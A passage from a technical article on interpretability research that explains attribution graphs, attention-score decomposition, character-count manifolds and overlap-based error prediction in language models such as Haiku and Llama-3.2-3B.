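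Addition problems rule out this alternative. The sums 0+0 and 5+5 end in 0, while 0+5 and 5+0 end in 5. This pattern is an XOR, so no model can get all four last digits right by adding one score per input digit. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. They found features for pairs of last digits, such as one for numbers ending in 6 and 9 that promotes answers ending in 5. These features are clearly conjunctions, and one can check them on every sum in this range.

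The poem experiments by Lindsey and colleagues include a control of the kind in step 4. The model, Haiku, completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break before the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the prediction for the last word, but only when the experimenters intervened at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words like this in about half of the poems they examined.

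Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as a biased sample of successes. Several limits contribute to this:

- Error nodes have no explanation. In a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.
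- The graphs contain only active features. One of Haiku's circuits has "can't answer" features that known names such as "Michael Jordan" switch off. To find it, the researchers had to compare the graph with one for the invented "Michael Batkin".
- Features are often too specific. In twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active in all of them. Researchers therefore group features by hand, and the "Texas" in the diagram is such a group.
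- Part of the agreement is automatic. The intervention method holds early layers at preset values, so the effects on features there must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the best evidence for this reason.

Researchers can run similar tests on other models with trained transcoders. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* computes the graphs and lets users set features to chosen values.

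### Explaining where a head attends

When attention patterns are held fixed, a graph can show that a head copied a word but not why it attended to that word. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph only traces the second "Sally" to the first.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by writing each attention score as a sum over pairs of features, one from each of the two positions. They found that the heads responsible for predicting "Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at the first "Sally" in these heads' scores alone, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead.

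This intervention required changing 3–10% of all the model's heads, but fewer than half as many when the attention patterns of the other heads were frozen. Kamath and colleagues suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. If so, changing a single head could have no effect even when the proposed explanation is right.

Their most relevant example for composition is how the model judges whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attends from the color to "banana" when the two fit, and another set does so when they don't. There was no clear evidence that the model first works out the banana's color and then compares it with the stated one. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, only in the inputs to these heads' attention scores, changed the answer from "yes" to "no". The same heads also distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. So the attention score itself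 can compute whether two features fit together.

The method explains individual attention scores, but the attention pattern also depends on the scores of competing positions. Kamath and colleagues can list those scores but have no automatic way to identify which ones matter. They also use sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so one feature no longer influences another linearly through a feed-forward layer.

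Some of the 2026 feature-pair papers discussed earlier extend the same decomposition. Another approach replaces attention as well as the feed-forward layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs built this way for Qwen3-1.7B, using sparse attention components from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

### Comparing two counts on a curve

To predict where a line ends in text with a fixed line width, a model must count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traced this computation in Haiku.

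The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. Yet a linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, which on its own would suggest that the model stores the count along one direction. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the remaining 1.5% would still correspond to a typical error of about five characters, enough to misjudge whether a short word fits.

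The comparison happens in an attention head. In a simplified version, the model stores the count $i$ at the angle $\theta i$ on a circle and the line width $w$ at the angle $\theta w$. If the head's matrix rotates one of them by the angle $\theta c$, the score is

$$\cos\big(\theta(w-i-c)\big),$$

which is largest when exactly $c$ characters remain. With a single number for each quantity, the score would contain only their product, which keeps growing as either number grows and has no peak at a particular difference.

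A single circle doesn't separate nearby character counts well enough. If 150 positions make up one full turn, two counts that are ten characters apart still have a cosine similarity of 0.91. Adding circles that turn two and three times over the same range uses six dimensions in total and reduces the average similarity to 0.63. It also causes interference between distant counts, because the similarity falls below zero and then rises again as the counts get farther apart. Gurnee and colleagues found these ripples in Haiku.

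One head's output is similar when 5 or 17 characters remain, so Haiku adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets. It represents the resulting estimate of the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary ranked a position that needs a line break above one that doesn't 91% of the time.

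The interventions support this account. Gurnee and colleagues changed Haiku's prediction of a line break by replacing the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for a different count. They also found that some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in software change logs. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction.

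The study supports a linear account of storage and reading, since fixed matrices write, rotate and read the count. But it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that each quantity has one direction. Ten ordinary features can still describe the curve, each active over a range of counts, with two or three active at a time. In that description, however, a single rotation becomes a long list of pairwise interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". They first tried to find the mechanism with one-dimensional probes and made little progress. This case is a reason for a general theorem to allow feature values that are low-dimensional vectors.

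### Connections and accidental overlaps

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt. The inner products $w_{st}=b_t^\top a_s$ don't depend on the prompt, so a table of them covers the whole model, but it includes both learned connections and interference. If $b_t^\top a_s$ isn't zero, the model may have learned to compute $t$ from $s$, or the two vectors may overlap only because of superposition.

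The size of an overlap alone can't distinguish a real connection from chance. In 10,000 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically overlap by 0.01. If a feature has 30 million possible sources, about 40,000 of them would overlap with it by more than 0.03 by chance, so a real connection of that strength would not stand out.

Ameisen and colleagues filter the weights by how often features occur together. They multiply each weight by the average value of the source when the target is active:

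$$\frac{\mathbb E[z_tz_s]}{\mathbb E[z_t]}\,w_{st}.$$

A real source with weight 0.03 that has the value 1 in half of these cases gets a score of 0.015. An accidental source with weight 0.05 that has the value 1 in one case out of a million gets a score of 0.00000005. For a feature related to games, using this score removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones such as "ultimate frisbee".

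The filter has two weaknesses. A tiny weight can get a high score just because two features often occur together. And if a source feature always switches the target feature off, the two are never active together, so the score is 0 however strong the connection is. The filter would remove the link from "Michael Jordan" to "can't answer" for this reason. Restricting the features to a narrow task can work better. Among the features active on two-digit sums, most connections made sense, such as those from "6+9" and "7+8" to "say a number ending in 5".

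Accidental weights also have real effects whenever their source is active, and the transcoders give a rough estimate of how many features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active per token on average. With these counts, random directions and an error of one half, the earlier formulas give a sufficient width of about 17 million dimensions for accuracy on every input, or about 42,000 if rare failures are acceptable. The count of 235 covers all layers and depends on how the researchers trained the transcoder. Even so, a guarantee for every combination of features seems unattainable for real models.

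### Predicting errors from angles

If interference limits composition, a model should fail more often on pairs of concepts whose vectors overlap. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested this without running the model on the combined questions. For a set $S$ of concept vectors, they measure

$$\max_{i\in S}\ \frac1{|S|}\sum_{j\in S,\,j\ne i}|\cos(a_i,a_j)|,$$

which for two vectors is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them.

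One task used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. Lu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model answered each step correctly on its own, and used its activations on those steps as the concept vectors. In another task, they asked for facts in ten languages and compared the activations for the English version of the question with directions typical of the target language.

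They ranked the questions from most to least overlap and scored the ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve. This area is roughly the share of flagged questions that are real failures, averaged over the ranking as more questions are flagged. A random ranking would score about the same as the overall failure rate.

| Model and task | Failure rate | Score of the ranking | Correlation of overlap with correct answers |
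|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, two steps | 0.784 | 0.873 | −0.21 |
| OLMo-7B, two steps | 0.786 | 0.836 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, two steps | 0.603 | 0.699 | −0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, facts in Dutch | 0.219 | 0.419 | −0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, facts in Korean | 0.710 | 0.769 | −0.09 |

The failure rates are striking in themselves. Llama-3.2-3B failed 78% of two-step questions even though it could answer each step.

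The ranking beat the failure rate for Llama-3.2-3B in all ten languages, and for two other models in 19 of 20 combinations of model and language. But the effects are small for individual questions, since a correlation of −0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation. The paper's correlations of around 0.9 are for averages over large groups of questions.

The result for two-step questions also depends on how the data are prepared. Activations cluster by type of question, and Lu and colleagues first subtract each cluster's average. Without this step, the correlation for Llama-3.2-3B changes sign, to +0.18. They explain that overlap and difficulty both differ between clusters, which hides the negative relationship within them.

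Lu and colleagues also trained small transformers on SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice". In 11 of 13 settings, overlap predicted errors better than word frequency or how often the words occurred together. In another experiment, 75 networks saw identical training data but started from different random weights. For each network, they ranked the predictions from all 75 geometries from worst to best. A network's own geometry ranked 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance. So the details of a network's geometry add some predictive information, but most of the predictive information is common to all the networks.

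The theory behind the measure predicts a modest effect. Lu and colleagues argue that a model's actual probes deviate slightly from ideal ones, and that the resulting error is at most proportional to the length of the activation vector. For two active features with vectors of length 1, that length is $\sqrt{2+2\cos\theta}$. It rises by only 38% when the cosine goes from 0 to 0.9, and it falls when the vectors point in opposite directions, although the measure counts this as interference too. Garg and colleagues showed that two representation vectors can be close together without interference if the probes differ. The study therefore provides a useful warning sign, but showing that overlap causes the errors would require changing the angles and observing the effect.

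### Composition or refinement

Every layer of a language model adds to the same residual stream, so later layers could just strengthen or correct what earlier layers wrote instead of building new features out of earlier ones.

One way to measure how much a model's features build on each other is to count the steps in an attribution graph between the words of a prompt and the predicted next word. For one prompt in an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder. Both figures are far below 18, but neither is a direct count of composed steps.

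Graphs built with a separate transcoder for each layer contain repetition. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path had seven steps, all through features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merges such a chain into one feature that writes to many layers, which makes the graph easier to read but can also hide genuine steps. In the same example, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other from layer to layer, but the cross-layer graph did not show these interactions.

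A better measure would count a new feature only if no linear probe could have read it from the layer before, and if intervening on the earlier feature changed it. It is uncertain whether the "Texas" step meets this standard. If only one city is named at a position, "Texas" is the sum of the features for Texan cities, which a linear probe can already read from the earlier layer.

The line-break circuit involves both refinement and composition. Five attention heads in the first layer predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and six more heads, most of them in the second layer, refine this estimate, raising the $R^2$ to 0.97. Two steps of composition follow. Heads that compare the count with the line width produce the number of characters remaining, and late layers combine that number with the length of the next word. The experimenters changed the intermediate quantity at each of these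 two steps, and the prediction changed.
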